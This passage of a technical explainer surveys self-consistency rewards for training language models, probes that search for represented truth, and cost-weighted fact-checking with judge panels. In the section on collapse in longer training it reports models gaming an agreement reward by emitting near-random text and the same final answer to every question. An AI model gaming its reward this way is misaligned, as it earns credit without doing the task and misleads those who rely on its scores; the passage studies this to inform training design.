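| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
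| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on consistency did nearly as well on MATH-500 as the same model trained on the test's correct answers. A single answer from the consistency-trained model was also more accurate than a majority vote over 64 answers from the original model.

Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues limited most models' responses to 3,072 tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used an average of 2,339 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems before training and 624 afterwards. A model that often reaches the limit, or puts its answer in the wrong format, can score much higher by learning to finish within the limit and format its answer correctly. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, also point out that Qwen models improve even when the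 rewards are unrelated to correctness.

The gains also depended on the model's starting ability. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, its score rose 45.4 percentage points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and so correctly earned 0.

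The 92% is only partly reassuring, because when the majority answer is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is wrong too. In the example with probabilities 0.45 and 0.35, only the scattered 20% of responses would get the correct reward. If the model improves on such a question, it is probably because of training on other questions.

### Improvement despite wrong votes

Training on one question can change the answers to others because they all depend on the same parameters. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. The model's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three of them. They then trained it separately on six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong. Each time, it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on, where its most confident answers had tended to be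 right even though its usual answer was wrong.

The model was also trained with the majority reward on 32 problems selected because its majority answer was wrong. Almost every vote during training was wrong as well, but the model's scores on two other maths tests still rose.

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation. The training program adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions, often 256, before it changes the model. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

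The adjustments from correct labels partly share a direction, so in a large batch their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. If the errors from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the batch size then gives about four times the useful signal but only twice the error.

For purely random mistakes, the result is exact. If *G* is the adjustment that correct rewards would produce, and each reward is flipped with probability ε, the expected adjustment is

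$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,G$$

With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected adjustment is 40% as large but points the same way.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by comparing the adjustments from different rewards with those from an answer key. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and a negative number means a partly opposite direction. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

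| Reward | Rewards that are wrong (%) | Similarity to the answer key's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on response length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Answer key with random errors | 30.8 | 1.04 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on response length | 31.4 | −0.13 |

They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the majority reward for 20 steps. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems outside the training set. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples from the original model would have gotten right by chance.

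The answer key still gave better results. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with the majority reward and to 84.5% after training with the key. The runs were short and used only one model. Wilson and colleagues expect the majority reward to fail where many questions share an error, as with common misconceptions, but they did not test this.

### Collapse in longer training

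Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers, and tested it on other problems. After training on two of the sets, its best scores matched those from training with correct answers. When it was trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its scores at first rose about as fast as they did with correct answers, but they peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with correct answers kept improving them.

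The reward suddenly rose as the scores fell. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer.

The same pattern appeared on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data. He et al. varied the training settings and tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. One reward for confidence made the answers too short, and two others made the model repeat itself.

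Some models can train this way for longer than others before failing. In tests by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell almost to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a model of the same size that had also trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model tested failed in prolonged training except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths-specialised model. That model remained stable when rewarded for matching the majority answer, but collapsed when rewarded for confidence.

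Wrong labels seem to be a major cause of the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before the model's performance collapsed. When the researchers left out the wrong labels, training remained stable. Identifying wrong labels requires an answer key, but Shafayat and colleagues found remedies that need less outside information. Training only on the one-third of DAPO problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse without a key. Taking all the labels from the original model also kept training stable, because the labels could no longer change as the model changed.

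He and colleagues had more lasting success on an arithmetic puzzle similar to the Game of 24. They rewarded the model based on its own verdict on whether its solution worked. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving. They call this an external reward, although it came from the model itself. The method may have worked because a solution to such a puzzle can be checked without outside facts.

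#### Why larger training sets can be worse

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, using the same number of steps for each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which every question has two possible answers, plus and minus. Each question has its own parameter, and all the questions share another that makes plus more likely on every question. At first, half the questions lean towards plus and half towards minus, so their effects on the shared parameter cancel.

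Random sampling then upsets the balance slightly, and the shared parameter moves towards, say, plus. Undecided questions become more likely to produce a plus majority, which moves the parameter further towards plus. Questions with a firm answer are less affected. The outcome depends on whether the answers become firm before the shared bias grows large enough to change them.

In a larger training set, each question gets a smaller share of the training and so takes longer to settle, while the shared parameter receives the effects of all of them. Collapse begins at roughly this number of questions:

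$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance and λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each question. *G* is larger when the model is less confident at the start. With three samples per vote, *G* is 0.51 if the model initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time and 1.36 if it gives them 55% of the time. The less confident model would therefore collapse with fewer than half as many questions. The simplified model predicts no collapse if the initial rate is above about 79%.

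Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, predictions based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. The theory supports a shared bias as the cause but cannot yet give a safe number of questions for a real LLM.

### Searching a model for what it represents as true

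Some researchers use consistency to find out what a model already represents as true, without changing the model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*. It turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes (*x*<sup>+</sup>) and one that answers no (*x*<sup>−</sup>). A probe reads the model's hidden states for each statement and gives a probability that the statement is true. It trains without labels, by minimising this loss over *n* questions:

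$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p(x_i^+) - (1-p(x_i^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term penalises indecision. Without it, a probe that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 0. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13.

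Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 also gives a loss of 0.01. A probe that labels true and false statements correctly therefore has the same loss as one with every label reversed.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties unrelated to truth can satisfy the same loss. (Farquhar later led the work on semantic entropy.) Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of words. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. A probe could give the "yes" statement a probability of *h* and the "no" statement 1 − *h*. The loss for every question is then

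$$\big(h-(1-(1-h))\big)^2 + \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0 + 0$$

A perfect truth detector also has a loss of 0, so the loss gives no reason to prefer it to a probe that checks for an even number of words.

The proof doesn't establish which property a probe will find in practice, because some properties are easier to detect in the hidden states than others. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, probes seemed to pick up whichever feature was most prominent, even when it was not the model's knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that contrast-consistent search first removes the most prominent difference between the statements, the wording of "yes" and "no". The method then relies on truth being the next most prominent difference, which it may not be.

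### Labels chosen to fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) introduces a related method that chooses labels for a whole dataset so that the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. For instance, the claims that a sum is 40 and that the same sum is 25 cannot both be labeled true.

In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every example and a program resolves the contradictions. The program then divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the other groups and uses that copy to relabel the examples in the group left out. It resolves any new contradictions and repeats the process several times.

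The tasks included judging solutions to GSM8K problems and answers to TruthfulQA questions. The main result, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues summarise it in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, was that models trained on these labels were about as accurate on several datasets as models trained on correct labels.

Anthropic also reports using the method to train a *reward model* (a model that scores the quality of responses) without human labels. On RewardBench, it chose the better of two responses more often than a version trained on human labels. Anthropic then used it to train an assistant, which beat an assistant trained with human supervision in a comparison judged by another Claude-based model. The RewardBench result is better evidence because the comparison of assistants relied on a model as the judge.

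Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for concepts already prominent in the model. It could not recover an arbitrary personal preference, such as a liking for poems about the sun. It also struggles with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into the prompt at once.

Later tests suggest that the first limit also matters for truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues added distracting features to the GSM8K examples. A feature related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Differences in punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points and differences in grammatical tense by less than 2. On a dataset of political claims, most methods labelled the claims by political stance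 even when prompted to judge whether they were factually correct. No method they tried was reliable across all their tests.

### When the favoured answer is true

Training on consistency works for a given question only if the model already favours the right answer. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.45 and another with probability 0.35, repeatedly rewarding the most common answer strengthens the first, whichever is true. Similarly, methods that search for coherent labels find the truth when the distinction between true and false is the most prominent one in the model, and otherwise tend to find something else.

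The condition is looser when a model trains on many questions. The model can improve even when many of its votes are wrong, as long as the errors are not biased in the same direction. But as training continues, a bias towards one answer can spread to all the questions.

It is hard to predict which will happen. He et al. suggest a short trial run that measures how many steps a model takes to collapse. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from later training with correct answers. The trial requires an answer key, although He et al. present it as needing none, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. A small amount of outside information can be enough, though. Shafayat et al. kept 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their correct answers, and used them to stop training close to peak performance.

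## Deciding when an answer needs outside evidence

Three small models can judge a claim for a tiny fraction of a cent, while a careful check by people can cost several dollars. Many systems therefore run a consistency check on every answer and look for evidence on only some of them. If a system looks for evidence only when the models disagree, it never checks the errors they share against that evidence.

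### Consulting a second model in doubtful cases

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, use repeated sampling to decide when to consult a second model. They sample ten answers from the generator at temperature 1, and a small entailment model scores every pair of answers from 0 (no entailment) to 1 (full entailment). The generator's inconsistency is 1 minus the average score:

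$$d = 1-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e(a_j,a_k)$$

Here *m* is the number of samples and *e*(*a<sub>j</sub>*, *a<sub>k</sub>*) is the score for one pair. The system accepts the answer if *d* is below a lower threshold and rejects it if *d* is above an upper one. If *d* is between the two, the system samples ten answers from a second model and accepts the original answer only if the two models' answers mostly entail each other. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7, for example, it would accept an answer with a *d* of 0.05, reject one with 0.9 and check one with 0.4 against the second model's answers.

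A second model helps because it adds information. Xue and colleagues estimated the best result that any method could get from the generator's samples alone by training a neural network on the pairwise scores and the correct labels. The best existing formulas already came close to this estimate, so a better formula would add little. Including a second model's answers raised the estimate, even when the second model was weaker than the generator.

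In tests of 20 pairs of models on three question-answering datasets, consulting Llama-3-70B raised the AUROC by up to 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. To keep 95% of that gain, the system had to consult it on 72% to 86.5% of the questions. Consulting it on about 40% to 48% was enough to keep 70% of the gain. The thresholds came from 400 questions with known answers, so the method needs some ground truth to start.

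The rule never sends a self-consistent error to the second model, because *d* is close to 0 and the system accepts the answer at once. Yet Tan and colleagues found a second model especially useful on these errors. A developer could lower the first threshold until the second model checks these answers too, but it would then also check nearly all the correct answers, and the saving in computation would disappear.

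A system can also use a judge's stated confidence in place of agreement. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a cascade that does this when checking claims against documents. Jev, a decision model that writes no text, judges each claim first, and its confidence determines whether GPT-6 Astra also judges it. This has the same weakness as using agreement, since a claim that Jev confidently misjudges never reaches GPT-6 Astra.

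### Checking the claims that a panel accepts

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) treats agreement among judges as a possible warning sign. It measures how often the judges on a panel accept the same false claims. If they share too many errors, it checks every claim the panel accepts against a reference.

Zhou and Lin tested a panel of three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on claims from FEVER, a dataset of short statements that annotators had checked against Wikipedia. They took 300 true claims and made a false version of each by changing a number. In a second set of 300, they changed a name. One altered claim gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as July 14, 2013, when the correct date was July 12. All three judges accepted the claim, but they rejected it when given a reference with the correct date.

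#### False-consensus lift

JuryProbe uses two measures of shared error, both calculated only on false claims. The first is the average error correlation between pairs of judges. The second is *false-consensus lift*:

$$L = \frac{q_{\text{observed}}}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}$$

The numerator is the share of false claims that all three judges accept. Each *p* is one judge's false accept rate, so the denominator is the share they would all accept if their errors were independent. If each judge accepts 40% of false claims, the expected share is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If all three accept 19.2%, the lift is 3.

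On the altered numbers, the error correlation was 0.40. All three judges accepted 19.3% of the false claims, which is 2.7 times the expected share. On the altered names, the correlation was 0.37 and the lift was 13.2, although the judges unanimously accepted only 3% of the false claims. (Zhou and Lin's headline figures for lift, 3.1 and 18.1, leave out false claims that GPT-4o also failed to reject.)

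A high lift therefore doesn't mean that a panel makes many mistakes. Three judges that each accept 5% of false claims should almost never all be wrong on the same claim, so a single unanimous error among 300 claims gives a lift of 27. Zhou and Lin found a lift of 54.6 on another set of claims because of one unanimous error among 296. Developers also need to look at the false accept rate.

#### Which claims to check

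Zhou and Lin compared several rules on test sets of 150 true and 150 false claims. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data. The reference check used the same three judges and took their majority verdict. *F* and *T* are percentages.

| Rule | Numbers: *F* | Numbers: *T* | Numbers: claims checked | Names: *F* | Names: *T* | Names: claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7 | 58.1 | 0 | 11.9 | 63.9 | 0 |
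| Unanimous vote, no references | 20.1 | 27.3 | 0 | 3.5 | 39.4 | 0 |
| Check claims on which judges disagree | 20.1 | 76.2 | 140 | 3.5 | 84.1 | 102 |
| Check claims picked at random | 21.2 | 79.2 | 151 | 7.4 | 77.6 | 114 |
| Check every claim the majority accepts | 0 | 58.1 | 151 | 0 | 63.9 | 114 |
| Check every claim | 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 300 |

Requiring unanimity halved both the false and the true accepts on the altered numbers. The ratio *T*/*F* therefore stayed at about 1.4, and a unanimous verdict was no better evidence than a majority verdict. On the altered names, the ratio rose from 5.4 to 11.3, so a unanimous verdict was stronger evidence.

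Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed left the same false accept rate as the unanimous vote. The system caught every false claim in that group by checking it against the references, but it never looked up the false claims that all three judges had accepted. Checking every accepted claim removed those too, but it could not raise *T* above 58.1% because the system never checked the true claims that the majority had rejected.

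Running the reference check on both the disagreements and the unanimous accepts, and skipping only the unanimous rejections, could do better. The reference check made no mistakes on these two sets, so by these figures the combined rule would have accepted 76.2% of the true claims with altered-number counterparts and none of the false ones. It would have needed about 211 checks instead of 300.

The perfect results depend on unusually convenient references. Each false claim was a true claim with one detail changed, and the reference directly contradicted that detail, so the judges only had to notice the difference.

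#### When the evidence is hard to find

Zhou and Lin also used SciFact, a set of scientific claims with abstracts that support or contradict them. Without references, the panel accepted 40 of 190 false claims (21.1%) and 113 of 190 true ones (59.5%). When the judges checked those accepted claims against the full abstracts, they still accepted 3 of the false claims and 96 of the true ones.

They then replaced the abstracts with the single sentence that a simple keyword search ranked highest. The search missed the relevant evidence for 70% of the false claims. False accepts still fell to 1.6%, but true accepts fell to 29.5%, or 56 claims. The judges rejected about half of the true claims they had previously accepted. A low false accept rate can hide a poor search, because judges often reject a claim when the text they are given doesn't support it.

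Larger judges still accepted false claims when they had no references. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 false SciFact claims, 21 of them unanimously, compared with 10 unanimous false accepts for the small panel. Checking the accepted claims against the abstracts reduced the larger panel's false accepts to 2.

#### When the reference does not address the error

On another test, checking everything made the results worse. Zhou and Lin added a self-contradictory statement to each of 300 true claims. A hypothetical example is "The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620, and a siege that began in 1640 ended in 1635". An encyclopedia article may confirm the battle's date without mentioning the siege.

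The panel accepted only 1.3% of these claims by majority vote without references. When it checked every claim against a reference, *F* rose to 13.8%, although *T* also rose, from 55.2% to 100%. The prompt required only that a claim be consistent with the reference, so a statement the reference doesn't mention could pass. The prompt for GPT-6 Astra in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* is stricter because it requires the model to reject a claim if the evidence lacks any important part of it. Checking only the claims the panel had already accepted avoided the problem and left *F* at 0.9%.

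#### When the rule calls for references

JuryProbe flags a panel as risky if the error correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and the excess of unanimous errors is unlikely to be due to chance. To test the last condition, it shuffles each judge's errors among the false claims 3,000 times and counts how often the shuffled errors coincide as much as the real ones.

When its rule flags a panel, JuryProbe checks every accepted claim against a reference, so it can save reference checks only when it leaves a panel unflagged. It left the panel unflagged in all ten trials on the self-contradictory claims, avoiding about 85 reference checks per 300 claims and raising *F* by 0.4 percentage points. On SciFact, it flagged the panel every time. On CREAK, a set of commonsense claims, it flagged the panel in eight of ten trials even though the majority accepted only 2.9% of false claims. Zhou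 and Lin acknowledge that they haven't shown when a panel's agreement on natural claims is safe to trust.

The rule also doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Its thresholds were chosen after the results for altered numbers were known, and a user cannot set them to keep false accepts at or below a chosen limit, such as 2%. In two trials on a set with altered attributes, the rule did not flag the panel, although the panel accepted 4.0% and 4.7% of false claims. Checking the accepted claims would have reduced these rates to at most 0.7% and 1.3%.

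### Which evidence to provide

A system that seeks outside evidence can still get the wrong kind. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared several options in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0, on about 6,100 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1 over the six ratings, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

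Models without a reasoning mode scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 when working from memory, and those with one scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited a page. When given summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles instead, the best models scored about 0.9.

That last figure is a poor measure of how well the models weigh evidence, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database search almost always found the article about the claim, so a model could score well by copying the rating. The web-search results have a similar problem, since the two GPT models linked to the original PolitiFact article in 44% to 46% of their answers without the summaries. The study shows that access to an existing fact-check helps a great deal, but a new claim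 won't have one. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Other comparisons give the model evidence without a verdict. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), replacing search results with human-selected evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On climate claims from social media, Llama models were less accurate with search results than with the claim alone. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), selected evidence improved accuracy by up to 20 points on one dataset but only modestly on another.

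Even the right document can mislead a model. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims that each misrepresented a real study, for instance by generalising too far from its results. The models judged each claim from memory, with relevant passages from the study, or with the full study. The table shows the percentage of these claims that they called correct.

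| Model | From memory | Selected passages | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.5 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.7 | 26.6 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.7 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 19.8 | 23.8 |

All four models accepted more false claims when they had the study. A plausible reason is that the study contains the findings that the claim distorts, so a reader has to notice what those findings do not establish. With the full study, Claude Opus 4.7 gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, so repeating the question would not have exposed its mistakes.

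The comparison is somewhat biased against the documents. Expert reviews of the claims were already on the public web, so the models may have learned the verdicts in training. They were also given a different prompt when judging from memory. Because the test contained no true claims, a model that called everything incorrect would have scored perfectly. The results still show that developers should measure false accepts with the evidence the system will use. For a claim that misuses a study, useful evidence might include an expert review or other studies of the same question.

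### Testing a judge with planted errors

One way to measure false accepts is to put errors into correct answers and see whether the verifier finds them. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* with 100 questions and reference answers from Natural Questions. An LLM reworded each correct answer, then produced four versions with progressively more errors.

The first altered version of an answer about American independence moved the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The next changed the year to 1781. The last version also had the colonies winning independence from Spain instead of Britain. A good judge should score each version lower than the one before.

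All the judges had the reference answer. Some gave the whole response a single score, while others split it into claims, compared each claim with the reference and combined the results. Gharsallah and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and the level of error, where −1 would be ideal. It ranged from −0.62 to −0.74 for the single-score judges and from −0.82 to −0.87 for the methods that split the response. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both groups, went from −0.74 when it scored whole responses to −0.83 when it split them into claims and a small entailment model compared the claims with the reference.

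The study's design favours methods that split an answer into separate facts, because the errors were changes to separate facts and these methods in effect count the wrong ones. A judge that looked for one decisive error might score the answers differently without being worse. Some of the changes also did not affect the answer to the question. The study reports correlations, so it does not show how many false answers a verifier with a fixed cut-off would accept.

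Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Gharsallah and colleagues had two people compare the LLM's altered answers with an expert's. In most cases they had no clear preference, and they seldom agreed on the rest. The test did not include errors that a generator had made by itself. Planted errors help a developer find which types of mistake a verifier misses, but measuring how often the verifier misses them requires a sample of the generator's own mistakes.

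A verifier that rejects any edited text will do well on planted errors even if it can't distinguish true answers from false ones. Rewording some true answers without changing their meaning would test for this. Gharsallah and colleagues leave that test for later work.

### Choosing a check for 1,000 claims

In this example, a travel publisher uses an LLM to write 1,000 short claims a month, and three judge models read each claim without evidence. The publisher wants to use these measurements to decide which claims to check against sources. The counts and most of the prices are invented.

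People first check 200 claims chosen at random from the previous month. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about $7.50 per claim to have annotators check LLM answers against web sources. At that price, the sample costs about $1,500. The evidence was insufficient for 29% of the claims in that study, so replacing such claims could raise the cost.

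Each label needs a date because the correct answer may change, as when a museum changes its opening hours. Answers to 46% of the questions that Niwa and colleagues used could change over time. The label should also record whether the claim answers the reader's question or just adds background. Only a quarter of the claims in their study were direct answers, but all six LLMs they tested judged these less accurately than the background claims, a difference that an overall error rate would have hidden.

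In the publisher's sample, 160 claims are true and 40 are false. The judges' verdicts are as follows.

| Judges that accept the claim | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 112 | 12 |
| Two | 32 | 8 |
| One | 12 | 8 |
| None | 4 | 12 |

The majority accepts 144 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, so *T* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.50. With only 40 false claims, the real value of *F* could plausibly be between 0.35 and 0.65. Each judge accepts half of the false claims, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept the same five claims (12.5%). All three accept the same 12, a lift of 2.4.

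To learn more about the errors, the publisher changes a date in 80 of the true claims and a name in the other 80. The panel accepts 36 of the wrong dates and 12 of the wrong names, so it is clearly worse at catching wrong dates. Overall, it accepts 30% of the planted errors, compared with 50% of the LLM's own errors. Using the planted errors to estimate *F* would therefore make the panel look safer than it is.

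The publisher also runs the 200 original claims through a document check, using the same search it will use every month. This check accepts 152 true claims and 2 false ones, so its *T* is 0.95 and its *F* is 0.05. The next table scales the results up to 1,000 claims, 800 of them true, and assumes that the document check is equally accurate whatever the panel decided. The last three columns give the total cost of the checks, the number of false claims published and the number of true claims lost. Losing a true claim costs $5 throughout.

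| Rule | Claims checked | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | $2 per check, $40 per false claim | $7.50 per check, $40 per false claim | $7.50 per check, $100 per false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel majority only | 0 | 720 | 100 | $4,400 | $4,400 | $10,400 |
| Check disagreements | 300 | 769 | 64 | $3,315 | $4,965 | $8,805 |
| Check accepted claims | 820 | 684 | 5 | $2,420 | $6,930 | $7,230 |
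| Check everything | 1,000 | 760 | 10 | $2,600 | $8,100 | $8,700 |

The panel alone costs $4,400 at either price per check, because it uses no checks. At $2 per check, checking every accepted claim is cheapest. At $7.50, the panel alone is cheapest if a published error costs $40, but checking every accepted claim is cheapest if an error costs $100. Checking only the disagreements is never the best choice here, because 60 of the 100 false claims that the majority accepts have unanimous support.

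The cheapest option also depends on the cost of losing a true claim. If that cost were $10 instead of $5, checking everything would become the cheapest in the first price column, at $2,800 compared with $3,000 for checking only the accepted claims.

The publisher can also calculate the most it should pay to check an accepted claim:

$$c_{\max} = \pi\,d\,L_F - (1-\pi)\,r\,L_T$$

Here π is the share of accepted claims that are false, *d* is the share of these false claims that the check catches, and *r* is the share of true claims that it rejects. *L<sub>F</sub>* is the cost of publishing a false claim, and *L<sub>T</sub>* is the cost of losing a true one. With π = 100/820, *d* = 0.95, *r* = 0.05, *L<sub>F</sub>* = $40 and *L<sub>T</sub>* = $5, the limit is $4.41 per check. If *L<sub>F</sub>* is $100, the limit rises to $11.37. At all three sets of prices, the choice between using the panel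 alone and checking every accepted claim does not change across the plausible range for *F*.

The limit depends heavily on how common false claims are. In a similar calculation for the altered numbers, Zhou and Lin found that checking accepted claims against references was better than using no references as long as a reference cost less than 0.42 times as much as a false accept. Half of their claims were false. If only one in ten had been false and the panel's accept rates had stayed the same, the limit would have been about 0.08.

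These results hold only while the claims and models stay similar. Zhou and Lin simulated a panel that their rule had not flagged when the false claims were self-contradictory, then gradually replaced those claims with other kinds of false claims. The panel's false accept rate rose from 1.3% to 42.9% when all the false claims had altered numbers. Applying the rule to a new sample could reveal the change, but often failed to when the sample was small. When all the false claims had altered names, the rule flagged the panel in only 3 of 10 trials using a sample with 25 false claims, but in all 10 using a sample with 95.

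The publisher should therefore repeat the measurements when it changes the generator, judges, prompts or search, or starts covering a new subject. It could also have people check 50 random claims every month, including some that the panel rejected, for $375. Only about ten of those would be false, so it would take more than nine months to collect 95 false claims. After a major change, the publisher needs a larger sample straight away.
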